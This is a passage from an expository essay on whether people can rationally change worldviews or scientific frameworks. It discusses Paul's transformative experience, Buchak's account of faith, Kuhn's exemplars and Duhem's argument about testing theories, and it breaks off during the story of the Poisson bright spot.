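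In a recent experiment, arguing for the other side moved people towards it. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) studied 203 American students who held opinions on issues such as abortion. The researchers paired students who agreed with each other and randomly chose one of each pair to defend the opposite position. In the first sessions the pairs debated by anonymous text chat, and in later ones they wrote separate essays. Other students judged who had argued best and who was pretending, and participants earned a bonus for being both persuasive and believable.

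Students who wrote against their own view moved towards the other side by 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for those who defended their own view. In the debates, the figures were 0.61 and 0.19. Two to six weeks later, students who had argued against their own view were still 0.73 (writing) and 0.50 (debate) closer to the other side than at the start. The study excluded anyone with a neutral opinion, and some people with firm opinions will drift towards the middle anyway, so these shifts need to be compared with those of students who defended their own view. At the follow-up, writers who had argued the other side had still clearly moved further towards it than writers who had defended their own, but the difference was not clear among the debaters. The writing groups had only 52 students in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

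Students whom the judges found authentic changed their views no more than the others did, though one might expect them to have moved furthest if the change came from learning to see the issue from inside. Gamba and colleagues think that preparing the arguments mattered more than performing them well. This could be a rational effect, since people who look for reasons against their own view may find some good ones. But the researchers assigned each student the opposite of their original position, so the same exercise could push one student towards a belief and another away from it. It may have made overconfident people on both sides more moderate, but it can't have led all of them to the truth.

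There are also clear cases of people who learn a framework without adopting it. In the 1970s, the Black police officer Ron Stallworth posed as a white supremacist on the telephone so convincingly that the local Ku Klux Klan wanted him to lead its chapter, though he may have needed little more than skilled mimicry. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn is a better example. He learned to read Aristotle's physics in Aristotle's own terms, until passages that had looked like nonsense became reasonable, but he still thought that Newton's theory solved puzzles better.

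A defender of the fourth view could reply that moral and religious frameworks are different. Someone who can define sin but has never felt guilty as a believer does may be missing part of what the word means to believers. This is plausible, but it would go too far to say that nobody fully understands a faith without accepting it. Every critic would then be ignorant by definition, and preachers of incompatible faiths could all dismiss their critics this way. People who have left a religion are a counterexample, since many once felt everything that believers feel.

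### Whether a bilingual has neutral ground

Someone who has learned both frameworks still needs a standard for comparing them, and MacIntyre's example of a bilingual suggests that she may not have a neutral one. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) recounts the example, in which a person in Ireland around 1700 is at home among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. The Irish call one town Doire Colmcille, after the saint who founded a monastery there, while the English call it Londonderry. Each name implies a claim about whose town it is. She can point to the town on a map, but she has no third name that both communities would accept as a fair description.

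Physics is more helpful to her. Kuhn said that students must be able to describe objects and say where they are at what times before they can begin to learn Newton's terms. A follower of Aristotle can do this too. Someone who knows both theories can therefore use this shared vocabulary to record where a cannonball lands and see which theory predicted it better, even if she has no neutral language for everything else. In the Postscript, Kuhn even wrote that an "uncommitted observer" could usually tell a later theory from an earlier one by comparing how accurately they predict and how many problems they solve.

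The two Irish communities have no agreed result to check. MacIntyre would tell the bilingual to ask which community is failing by its own standards, which she can do without a neutral language. But both may be failing, or neither, and she has to decide how serious each failure is. If living in the second community was a transformative experience, one that changed what she values, she may now weigh those failures differently than she would have before she joined.

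## Whether one can rationally choose a new worldview

Unlike MacIntyre's bilingual, most people who think about joining another religion or way of life have never lived in it. They have to decide before they know what it is like, and by the time they find out, they may want different things. The American philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem well known with her book *Transformative Experience* (2014).

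### Paul's problem

Under standard decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a diner rates pineapple 7 out of 10 and thinks she is equally likely to rate durian, a pungent Asian fruit, 10 or 0. The expected value of durian is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she should order the pineapple.

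In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of the book, and in a later talk, Paul (2014) argues that people often can't fill in such numbers. Someone who has never eaten durian doesn't know what eating it would be like for her, and even chefs disagree about the fruit. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about. A transformative experience in the full sense is both, while eating durian is usually only epistemically transformative.

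Paul's main example is an imaginary chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it, and they say they would never go back but can't explain why to a human. Their advice is hard to use, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul thinks people deciding whether to have a first child are in a similar position.

Blanchard and Paul argue in *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement* that religious conversion fits the pattern too. A sceptic can listen to believers, but he can't know beforehand what it would be like to sense God's presence or how he would respond. He may also come to value things he now dislikes, such as submitting to God's will. Not every change of religious belief is like this, since someone may come to believe that a god exists and otherwise live much as before.

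Joining a religion also differs from becoming a vampire. A bite is enough to make someone a vampire, but a would-be convert can only do things that may lead him to believe, such as attending services. He can also talk to people who have left the religion, whereas Paul's story has no former vampires. And since people can learn a framework without adopting it, he can understand some of what he would be choosing before he converts.

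The most important difference is that a religion includes claims about the world. If the vampires are right that you will love your new life, there is little else they could be wrong about. But suppose Wittgenstein's king invites Moore to live at his court. Moore attends the ceremonies, makes friends, and after a few years believes that the world began with the king. He is happier than he ever was in Cambridge and wouldn't go back, but his new belief is false. An account of how to choose a worldview should address converts like him, who have no complaint about their conversion.

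### Choosing in order to find out

Paul recommends that people base such choices on whether they want to discover who they will become. They can value the discovery itself, however the new life turns out. This gives a sceptic a reason to try faith that he can understand now, but only if he is curious about it.

In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, Bykvist (2015) replies that many normal people, himself included, don't care about discovery in this way. He also thinks people can predict whether they will like an experience without knowing what it is like. If most people who share a woman's temperament are glad they had children, she has some evidence that she would be too. Paul worries that someone who followed such statistics against her own convictions would give up her autonomy. Bykvist answers that a woman who wants to be happy is pursuing her own aim when she uses evidence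 about what makes people happy.

People also make transformative choices for reasons that have little to do with their own experience. Faulkner takes an example from the philosopher John Campbell, in which someone accepts a teaching job in a bad part of town. She may expect the job to change her, but she takes it to help the children. Many converts likewise join a religion out of concern for God or other people.

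Neither curiosity nor good predictions would have protected Moore from accepting a false doctrine. He discovers what it is like to be one of the king's courtiers, and he could have correctly predicted from a survey of courtiers that he would enjoy it, but he needed to find out whether their doctrine was true.

In *The Paradox of Empathy*, Paul argues that people who care about truth should be open to evidence against their beliefs, but that a transformative experience might corrupt their ability to assess the evidence. Blanchard and Paul describe a sceptic who is happy to read arguments for God's existence but won't take up religious practice, because he fears becoming someone whose judgment he wouldn't now trust. They think this refusal can be reasonable.

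The same refusal would have kept Moore away from the court. But the king could also refuse to visit the ruins, for fear of becoming someone who counts tree rings. To be useful, the policy has to distinguish between experiences. The ceremonies would have given Moore the same belief whether or not it was true, whereas the king can count the tree rings himself, and the count might have been different.

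### Drifting and aspiring

The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised the problem before Paul did. In *Big Decisions*, she suggested that decision theory works for middle-sized decisions, just as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or outer space. She called making a big decision that transforms the person who makes it "opting". In *Opting*, a 1980s summary of the argument, she contrasted opting with converting and drifting.

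Someone who opts knows he is making a momentous choice. In a conversion like Saul's, a person suddenly acquires a new outlook without having deliberated about it. A drifter changes through small steps. He goes to a service with a friend, joins the choir, begins to say grace at home, and notices only later that he has become a believer.

Moore drifted into his new belief. Each step may have been sensible, since it is polite to attend a host's ceremonies, but he never asked himself whether to become a man who believes in the king. Ullmann-Margalit's distinction offers him some protection if he notices the drift in time, because he can then treat the next step as a decision and look for evidence while he still judges evidence by his old standards.

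The American philosopher Agnes Callard describes a more deliberate kind of gradual change in *Aspiration* (2018). In one of her examples, a student takes a music appreciation class. He doesn't love classical music yet, so he can't act on a music lover's reasons. But he wants more than a good grade, because he thinks the music has a value he can't fully hear. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the person grasps only in part. The student knows that his present reasons are inadequate and expects to find better ones as he learns.

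This fits many people who are exploring a religion more closely than the vampire story does, and it shows how someone could rationally take up a way of life before fully understanding what is good about it. An aspirant also expects to be wrong about some things and looks for correction, but he will get most of it from people who already live that way. The courtiers may tell Moore that his remaining doubts only show how much he still has to learn. The music student can also be sure that the symphonies exist, whereas a religious aspirant may be trying to appreciate something that does not exist.

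### Weighing the old self against the new

In another of Ullmann-Margalit's examples, a man put off having children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. When he finally had a child, he became just as boring, as he had predicted, and was happy. His old self disapproved of the change and his new self approved, so he couldn't decide whether he had made a good choice without deciding which self's values counted.

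An essay on Oxford University Press's blog raises this question about adopting a child. The prospective parent could rely on her current values, those of her possible future selves, or a compromise. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), in which people take a weighted average of the values their different selves give to each option. A simple version with two selves and made-up ratings out of 10 shows how much the result depends on the weights.

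| | Staying | Converting |
|---|---|---|
| Old self's rating | 8 | 3 |
| New self's rating | 2 | 9 |
| Average with equal weights | 5 | 6 |
| Average with weights of 0.7 (old) and 0.3 (new) | 6.2 | 4.8 |

With equal weights, the person should convert. With weights of 0.7 for the old self and 0.3 for the new, staying scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 and converting scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8, so she should stay. The two options tie when the old self's weight is 7/12, or about 0.58.

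It is hard to say what could determine the weights. They might depend on how long each self will last, which would usually favour conversion for the young. Or they might depend on how much each self has in common with the person choosing, and a more thorough conversion would then give the new self less weight. Past selves may also have a claim if they made sacrifices for something the person is now thinking of giving up. Pettigrew doesn't think there is a single rationally correct set of weights. If the chooser sets them herself, she will probably use her old values, which gives the old self an advantage from the start.

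The table also includes the new self's rating of staying, although that self will never exist if the person stays. If each option is instead rated only by the selves who would live through it, staying scores 8 throughout, because someone who stays keeps her old values. Converting still scores 6 with equal weights, so she should stay.

The ratings also have to be on the same scale. If the convert is so enthusiastic that his rating should be 20 instead of 9, converting scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.1 and wins even though his weight is only 0.3. A group could therefore improve its case just by making its members more fervent.

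Pettigrew's method does little to protect Moore, even if he has always cared about truth. His old self may have rated life at court a 3 partly because he didn't want to believe a falsehood. But his new self doesn't think the doctrine is false, so he deducts nothing for it and rates his life a 9. Giving the old self more weight would have kept Moore in Cambridge, but the same weighting would also keep the king at his court.

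### Pascal's advice

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God's existence, because they would gain eternal happiness if they were right. He advised those who couldn't believe to live as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came.

The American psychologist William James objected that a faith adopted by such calculation would lack the inner soul of real faith. Faulkner answers that someone who only acts like a believer doesn't have faith yet. Once he has it, he may be ashamed that self-interest ever moved him. Faulkner also cites psychological evidence that social pressure changes people's private judgments as well as their public behaviour.

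Pascal's method is risky because it can produce a false belief. Blanchard and Paul report the philosopher Daniel Garber's argument that living as a believer may reveal God to someone if God exists, but may also produce belief if God doesn't. Either way, the new believer will find his belief reasonable by his own standards, and he can't tell which case he is in. Moore could have ended up in the same position if he had followed similar advice from the king's courtiers.

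Garber thinks the new believer should go on believing but keep reviewing his evidence in case he is under an illusion. He should also be very cautious about acting on his new beliefs when the stakes are high. This would help Moore, and other people even more. If the king asked Moore to burn the old chronicles, for instance, he should refuse.

Blanchard and Paul add that some converts have learned no new facts but see the old ones differently. Such a convert disagrees with his former self, who was equally intelligent and well informed, and has no neutral way to tell whether he has advanced or gone backwards. Blanchard and Paul think he should respond as he would to a disagreement with any other equal. Some philosophers think such a disagreement should make people less confident, while others think they may stand firm. Only the first view would make Moore doubt his new belief, though he could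 still test it against his old one by trying to predict the rings in a beam from the ruins.

### Buchak on faith and commitment

Garber's believer keeps reviewing the evidence, but the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to stop looking for more. On her account in *Faith and Traditions*, people have faith in a claim if they are willing to take risks on it without seeking further evidence, and to carry on if evidence against it turns up. They must also have a positive attitude towards the claim, and their evidence must leave some doubt about it.

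Such a commitment can bring benefits that a tentative belief doesn't. A scientist may need to work on a theory for decades to show it is right, and a nun who leaves the convent whenever she has doubts won't gain much from convent life. Buchak counts only benefits people get if the belief is true, so she isn't defending wishful thinking.

In one of Buchak's numerical examples, a true belief is worth 1, a false belief 0 and suspending judgment 0.75. Commitment adds 0.2 to the value of a true belief, and abandoning a commitment subtracts 0.2. A woman starts out 90 per cent confident in her tradition. Committing herself to it has an expected value of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Believing in it for now, with a plan to suspend judgment if the evidence turns against it, has an expected value of only 0.925 on Buchak's assumptions about how often evidence misleads.

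Suppose she commits herself, and contrary evidence then lowers her confidence to 50 per cent. Keeping her belief is worth 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and giving it up is worth 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, so she should keep it. Someone who is also 50 per cent confident but never made the commitment can suspend judgment without losing the 0.2 and get 0.75, so he shouldn't adopt her belief. A theist and an atheist could therefore share all their evidence, agree that God's existence is as likely as not, and each rationally keep their own view.

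Buchak uses this to explain why conversion feels like a sudden break. The woman's confidence may fall gradually, but she keeps her commitment until giving it up becomes the better option, which in this example is when her confidence falls below 0.55 ÷ 1.2, or about 46 per cent. Buchak thinks this also explains why people in different traditions resist contrary evidence and draw different conclusions from the same facts, and that the explanation doesn't require the traditions to be incommensurable.

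Buchak's account protects a pleased convert better than accounts that weigh his values. His happiness doesn't count as a benefit of being right, and enough contrary evidence should end his commitment. Buchak also requires people to be fairly confident before they commit. Moore had no good evidence for the king's doctrine when he arrived, so he couldn't rationally have had faith in it then. If the ceremonies raised his confidence without giving him evidence, his later commitment is no better founded.

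But the contrary evidence has to reach him. Buchak mentions, as one benefit of commitment, that people can save time by ignoring sources that assume their belief is false. Ignoring those sources also makes them less likely to find out if they are wrong.

Another difficulty is that a sect could raise the cost of leaving by shunning anyone who leaves. If the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the woman should keep her belief until her confidence falls below 0.35 ÷ 1.2, or about 29 per cent. Buchak has in mind costs such as having to learn what one had ignored. Buchak also lets readers count only epistemic benefits, and it seems best to treat the costs in the same way, because the threat of shunning may give a member a good reason to stay in the community but no reason to think its doctrine true.

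### What can justify a conversion

Faulkner thinks that people can justify some changes of framework more easily than others. After a scientific revolution, scientists can defend the new theory by standards they have kept from the old one. Someone who chooses a transformative experience can defend her choice by what she cares about. A convert like Saul has neither defence, because his old and new outlooks share no standard that would decide between them and he didn't choose to change.

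Faulkner thinks practical reasoning has a limited role even here. Someone whose way of life is collapsing may hope that another one he knows of will resolve the crisis. Jonathan Lear called this "radical hope" in his account of Plenty Coups, who hoped that the Crow would revive in a form he couldn't yet understand. Such hope can justify joining in new practices, but it can't guarantee conversion. Faulkner compares this to going to sleep, since people can lie down and close their eyes but then have to let sleep come.

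The hope justifies trying the new way of life, but it doesn't show the beliefs that come with it are true. Moore wasn't in a crisis, so he lacked even this justification for taking part. A desperate man would have had this justification, and he might have been easier to convert to a false doctrine.

Faulkner accepts that a convert's reasons may carry no weight with people who haven't converted. He still thinks some frameworks are better than others, and he says young-earth creationism is as demonstrably wrong as any view can be. Other people may therefore know that a convert is mistaken even when they can't convince him.

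### Converting other people

Faulkner describes two ways to convert someone else. One is to state one's view and hope that hearing it brings a revelation, as Christian preachers do when they proclaim the word of Jesus. The preacher claims authority from God, which an unbeliever has no reason to accept before converting.

The other way is to involve people in a practice. Faulkner borrows an example from MacIntyre, in which an adult gives a child candy for playing chess. At first the child wants only the candy and would cheat to get it. Later the child may come to enjoy the skill and competition of the game. The child then has a reason to play well, and cheating would defeat that purpose.

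Blame can work in a similar way. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, a lieutenant-colonel regularly lends army money to a merchant named Trifonov, who returns it with interest. When Trifonov learns that the officer is about to lose his command, he keeps the last 4,500 roubles. Faulkner imagines that the officer had trusted Trifonov as a friend and now blames him for betraying that friendship. If Trifonov wants the officer's respect, the blame may lead him to see why a friend should repay the money. But Trifonov may just think the officer is a sucker, and then the officer has no other way to persuade him.

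These methods are better suited to teaching people what a practice is worth than to teaching them facts. The child who comes to love chess has discovered something enjoyable about it. The courtiers could likewise reward Moore with good dinners for attending the king's ceremonies until he loved the ceremonies for their own sake. He might be right to love them, but he would have learned nothing about the age of the earth.

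## What scientists learn from standard worked examples

Physics students learn through long practice, like the child who comes to value chess by playing it for candy, but the students expect practice to teach them facts about the world. In his 1969 Postscript, Kuhn argued that they learn many of these facts from solved problems, which he called "exemplars", and not just from the laws those problems illustrate. He thought this was the most novel and least understood part of his book.

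Philosophers of science had usually assumed that a student first learns a theory and then does exercises to practice applying it. Kuhn pointed out that students often read a chapter, feel they understand it perfectly, and then can't solve the problems at the end. They usually get unstuck by noticing that a new problem is like one they have already solved.

In Newton's second law, f = ma, force equals mass times acceleration. Kuhn called it a "law-sketch" because it takes a different form in each kind of problem. For a falling stone, the force is the stone's weight, mg, so the law becomes mg = ma. For a pendulum of length *l*, only part of the weight pulls the bob along its path, and the law becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), where θ is the string's angle from the vertical and d²θ/dt² is the rate at which its turning speed changes. A student who has memorised f = ma still has to learn which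 forces to count and how to write them down.

### From a rolling ball to a jet of water

Kuhn illustrated this with three discoveries, each modelled on the one before. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its starting height on a second slope of any steepness. He learned to see this motion as similar to that of a pendulum with all its weight at one point, which also swings up as far as it has swung down.

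Galileo's rules for falling bodies, v = gt and h = ½gt², together give v² = 2gh for the speed *v* of a stone that has fallen a height *h*. A body moving at speed *v* can likewise climb to a height of v²/2g. The same is true of a pendulum bob, and of the ball if one ignores friction and spin.

The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens wanted to know how a pendulum swings when its weight is spread out. As a simple case, suppose a very light rod carries two equal weights, 1 metre and 2 metres from the pivot. Someone pulls the rod to one side and lets go. By the time it hangs straight down, the inner weight has dropped 10 cm and the outer one 20 cm, so their centre of gravity has dropped 15 cm. Huygens imagined releasing the weights from each other during the swing, so that each continued as a separate pendulum like Galileo's. Their centre of gravity would then rise as far as it had fallen.

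At the bottom of the swing, the outer weight moves twice as fast as the inner one. The height a weight can climb depends on the square of its speed, so the outer weight will climb four times as far. The two heights must average 15 cm, which makes them 6 cm and 24 cm. The weights' centre of gravity returns to its starting height, though neither weight does. A weight about 1.67 metres from the pivot would drop 16.7 cm and climb the same distance, as it would if it were swinging alone. An ordinary pendulum of that length therefore takes the same time to swing as the rod.

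The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli then treated water flowing from a tank in the same way. His reasoning, in modern notation and for a wide tank with a small opening, is as follows:

1. The tank holds a mass *M* of water, whose surface is a height *h* above the opening. In a very short time, a small mass *m* flows out.
2. The tank has in effect lost a mass *m* from the top, and the same mass has appeared at the opening. The centre of gravity of all the water has therefore fallen by mh/M.
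3. The escaping water has a speed *v*, so it could climb v²/2g. The rest of the water is hardly moving, so this climb would raise the centre of gravity of all the water by (m/M) × v²/2g.
4. The fall must equal the possible climb, so mh/M = (m/M) × v²/2g. The masses cancel, leaving v² = 2gh, or v = √(2gh).

If the water's surface is 1.25 metres above the opening, the water leaves at about 5 metres per second. A stone dropped from the level of the surface would reach the level of the opening at the same speed.

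Eighteenth-century scientists summed up the principle behind all three cases as "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn thought these words would mean almost nothing to someone who didn't know the problems. Such a person might see water coming out of the tank sideways and have no idea what was supposed to be descending. Kuhn called what people learn by working through such cases "tacit knowledge", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

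The comparison with Huygens's pendulum helped Bernoulli find his answer, but it doesn't make the answer true. If water had lost most of its speed to friction in the opening, the comparison would have misled him. Bird (2012), in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, takes Kuhn to mean that scientists accept a new solution because they see its similarity to an exemplar, much as an art expert recognises a painter's work. But Bird quotes the art dealer Bendor Grosvenor's remark that only about half of the attributions by Max Friedländer, a famous expert who relied on a glance, are still accepted. A trained eye for similarity is valuable, but people need some other way to find out when it is wrong.

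### How experts and novices sort problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, tested whether training changes which problems look alike. They gave 24 textbook problems on cards to eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a term of mechanics. Each person grouped the problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper.

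The undergraduates mostly grouped problems by the objects in them. All eight put two problems about rotating discs in the same group, and seven did the same with two about blocks on slopes. The PhD students mostly grouped problems by the law needed to solve them. Six of them paired two problems that looked quite different but both called for conservation of energy. They made about as many groups as the undergraduates but took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30.

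Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 problems in which the same objects appeared under different laws. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. One novice sorted the set by objects, while a physics professor sorted all but one of the problems by the law the researchers had assigned to them. A fourth-year physics student came in between. He recognised force problems but separated those with springs from those with slopes. He was only one student, but his sorting suggests that people can learn to see problems differently gradually, and not only in a sudden switch like the one between duck and rabbit.

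Another novice, asked to talk about inclined planes, mentioned that a ball rolled down one frictionless slope will reach the same height on a facing one. He gave this result of Galileo's as a fact about slopes and didn't connect it with any wider principle. The experts talked about which laws to use and when, such as conservation of energy if the slope is smooth.

This last finding only partly supports Kuhn. He thought that people can learn to see problems as similar without being able to say how they are similar, and he advised against looking for a full set of criteria. Yet the physicists whom Chi and colleagues interviewed could state some of their criteria, such as the absence of external forces, or a clear "before and after". Kuhn could reply that a student who has heard these criteria still needs practice to recognise when a problem meets them. When the researchers asked people to circle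 the words they used to judge how hard a problem was, experts and novices chose many of the same words, but the experts had learned to infer more from them.

Because the study compared people at different stages and didn't follow anyone through their training, it can't show whether the difference came from worked problems, from lectures, or from students with a better eye for physics being more likely to take a PhD. The samples were also very small, with sixteen people in total. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, notes that the study inspired a great many others, often using card sorting, in physics and other fields. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, gave a similar task, including some of the original problems, to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and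 compared them with physics graduate students. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, they report that their findings contrast with those of Chi and colleagues. The sharp division between the original groups may partly reflect who took part.

### Revolutions as changes in learned similarity

If training teaches scientists which things are alike, a revolution might change what it teaches. *Kuhn's mature philosophy of science and cognitive psychology* (Andersen, Barker and Chen, 1996) develops this idea from Kuhn's example of a child learning to tell ducks, geese and swans apart. An adult names some birds and corrects the child's guesses about others. The child may come to rely on colour and beak shape while the adult relies on neck length, and they can still agree about every bird.

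Astronomers could learn their categories in the same way. A student of Ptolemy's system learned the word "planet" from examples that included the sun, the moon and Mars. In Copernicus's system, Mars was still a planet, but the sun was a star and the moon was a satellite. Andersen and colleagues describe such categories with "frames", which are charts of the features that matter and the values each can take. Some features were new after the Copernican revolution. Before Kepler, astronomers predicted the direction in which a planet would appear but didn't try to calculate its path through space.

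Andersen and colleagues also rely on experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others, who found that people consistently rate some members of a category as better examples than others. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people don't define most concepts by a list of necessary features. But people also rate some even numbers as better examples than others, though "even" has an exact definition. One of Bird's objections is therefore that the ratings may show how people recognise examples of a concept rather than what the concept means.

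In a later book, *The Cognitive Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Andersen, Barker and Chen explain anomalies as things that don't fit the existing categories. The South American screamer, for example, has the webbed feet of a water bird and the pointed beak of a land bird. But a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that some anomalies are just failed predictions. Newtonian astronomers, for instance, couldn't fully account for Mercury's orbit.

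Bird also cites revolutions that had little to do with categories. William Harvey estimated that the heart pumps about 250 kg of blood a day, far more than the liver could make from scratch, as the old theory required it to. In the twentieth century, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, which doctors had blamed on excess acid and stress. Doctors resisted the finding for some time, but they didn't have to learn a new way of classifying diseases to understand it. Learned similarities may explain why a follower of Ptolemy found it absurd to call the earth a planet, but they do much less to explain disagreements in which both sides understand the claim and one side doesn't believe it.

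### Winning over an outsider

An exemplar can persuade someone who hasn't had the training if it solves a problem they already have. Suppose a fountain builder wants to know how far a jet will reach. If the water surface in a tank is a height *h* above an opening, water leaves the opening horizontally at √(2*gh*). If the opening is a height *H* above the ground, the water takes √(2*H*/*g*) seconds to land, so it travels 2√(*hH*). When both heights are 1 metre, it should land about 2 metres away. The builder can check this with a tape measure, even if he has never thought about centres of gravity.

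One success gives him a reason to use the formula, but not yet to accept the rest of Bernoulli's mechanics. He has a better reason to accept it if he learns that the same principle also gives the right length for a pendulum, because a lucky guess about water would be unlikely to work for pendulums too. He doesn't have to see at first glance that the two problems are alike, as a physicist might, because he can follow the calculation for each.

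Moore could teach the king about tree rings in the same way. He could start with a tree the king remembers planting ten years ago and let him count ten rings. The king would then have tested the method himself and could apply it to an old beam from the ruins. If he still refused to accept the beam's age, he would be making an exception to a method that had worked wherever he could check it.

### What training can hide

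The habits that help people recognise a familiar problem can also make them see it where it doesn't exist. In 1934, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his group bombarded one element after another with neutrons. Often the nucleus absorbed a neutron and then gave off an electron, which turned it into the next element in the periodic table. When they reached uranium, the heaviest element then known, they split its nucleus but thought they had made element 93.

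The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that same year that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. Van Tiggelen and Lykknes report in *Ida Noddack and the fission proposal* that her suggestion went unnoticed. In a passage quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, she acknowledged that elements had previously changed only into their near neighbours. Every known case therefore supported Fermi's interpretation.

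Sime (2015) argues in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission* that chemists shared the blame. Physicists assumed that nuclear changes had to be small, while chemists wrongly expected elements beyond uranium to behave like transition metals. Some of the fragments did behave like that, so the chemistry seemed to confirm the physics, and the mistake lasted four years. Michael Pearson, replying to Sime in Physics Today, says that the many different half-lives should have warned researchers that something more complicated was happening. He adds that Fermi had been cautious about his claim, but his successors accepted it uncritically while the anomalies accumulated.

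A defender of exemplars can answer that other exemplars eventually corrected the mistake. In 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann thought they had produced radium from uranium. They tried to separate the supposed radium from barium by a standard method, which worked with real radium but failed with their substance. They concluded that the substance was barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium, although this went against everything they expected from physics.

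Training can also help people notice what doesn't fit. *Conceptual Development and Dynamic Realism* (Andersen, 2012) describes how Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while working with cathode rays. A coated screen across the room began to glow, although it was too far from the tube, and behind too many objects, for cathode rays to have caused the glow. Someone who didn't know how cathode rays normally behave would have had no reason to be surprised.

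Röntgen's screen was glowing when his training told him it shouldn't. The uranium researchers saw no such clear conflict with their expectations for four years, because nobody knew how a new element would behave and they could attribute almost any odd result to one. Correction is also slow when the people checking a result all learned from the same successes. Bird reports the philosopher Thomas Nickles's complaint that Kuhn's exemplars are all cases that worked, whereas reasoning from past cases usually draws on failures too. A student who has seen only successes may not recognize a failure. Moore would therefore teach the king better if he also showed him a tree that had formed no ring in a drought year and explained how to detect the missing year by comparing that tree with others.

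## Whether experiments and public demonstrations settle disputes between frameworks

Suppose Moore predicts that a beam from the ruins will have 80 rings, and the king's carpenter counts 79. Moore can keep the idea that trees grow one ring a year by saying that one year was too dry for a ring, that the carpenter miscounted, or that someone planed off the outer wood. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists are always in this position when a prediction fails.

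### Duhem's argument

Followers of Newton thought that light consists of tiny projectiles. Their theory implied that light travels about 1.33 times as fast in water as in air, while the wave theory implied that it travels only about three quarters as fast. In 1850, the French physicist Léon Foucault compared the two speeds with a rotating mirror and found that light is slower in water.

This looks like a refutation of the projectile theory. But nobody could have predicted the speed of light in water just from the claim that light consists of projectiles. They also needed assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles and how the apparatus works. If T is the theory, A₁ to Aₙ are the other assumptions, and O is the predicted observation, the reasoning is as follows:

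1. If T, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ are all true, then O is true.
2. O is false.
3. Therefore at least one of T, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ is false.

A physicist can conclude that T is false only by adding that all the other assumptions are true, which the experiment hasn't shown. Duhem compared physicists to doctors, who have to work out what is wrong from a patient's symptoms, rather than to watchmakers, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. He thought physicists could have kept the idea that light is made of projectiles and built a theory around it that agreed with Foucault's result, if they had cared enough to try.

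Duhem also described a case in which someone did find a way around an apparent refutation. Otto Wiener tried to refute a claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. The claim seemed to imply that a pattern of light and dark bands would appear, but no such pattern appeared. Henri Poincaré pointed out that one could keep the claim by changing an assumption about which kind of energy determines the brightness of light.

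Refuting one theory doesn't prove its rival either, because both may be false. François Arago, the French physicist who proposed the experiment that Foucault carried out, thought light had to be either a body or a wave in a medium. Duhem replied that James Clerk Maxwell had since described a third possibility, in which light is a periodic electrical disturbance.

Scientists can often answer Duhem by testing the other assumptions separately. Moore can ask a second carpenter to count the rings, and look for the missing year in other beams. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Someone is 90 per cent confident in a theory but only 50 per cent confident in the assumptions behind a prediction. For simplicity, treat the two as independent, and suppose the prediction is equally likely to fail if the theory, the assumptions or both are false. When it fails, three possibilities remain:

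- The theory is true and the assumptions are false: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
- The theory is false and the assumptions are true: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- Both are false: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

His confidence in the theory should now be 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82 per cent, only a little lower than before. But if separate tests had first raised his confidence in the assumptions to 99 per cent, the three figures would be 0.009, 0.099 and 0.001. The same failed prediction should then reduce his confidence in the theory to about 8 per cent.

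Duhem could point out that the separate tests rely on further assumptions, since even reading a thermometer takes some physics for granted. But opponents only need to agree on those assumptions, not prove them. Both sides in the dispute about light accepted the laws of reflection that Foucault needed for his mirror. People who disagree about more, such as an astronomer and a flat-earther who distrusts telescopes, may have fewer tests they both accept.

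Joy (1979) points out in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that Duhem's argument also doesn't show that people can save any theory by changing something else. The change has to fit the other evidence too. Duhem thought some rescues were unreasonable even though logic allowed them, and said physicists need "good sense" to recognise them. Kuhn later said, similarly, that physicists rely on shared values without a rule. Duhem's example was the French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who kept adding corrections to the projectile theory but gave it up after Foucault's experiment.

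### The bright spot

Biot had already encountered striking evidence for the wave theory three decades earlier. In 1818, Augustin Fresnel entered a paper on the wave theory for a prize offered by the French Academy of Sciences. The judges included Biot, Pierre-Simon Laplace and Siméon Denis Poisson, who all favoured the projectile theory of light, and Arago, who supported Fresnel. Poisson worked out from Fresnel's equations that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre.

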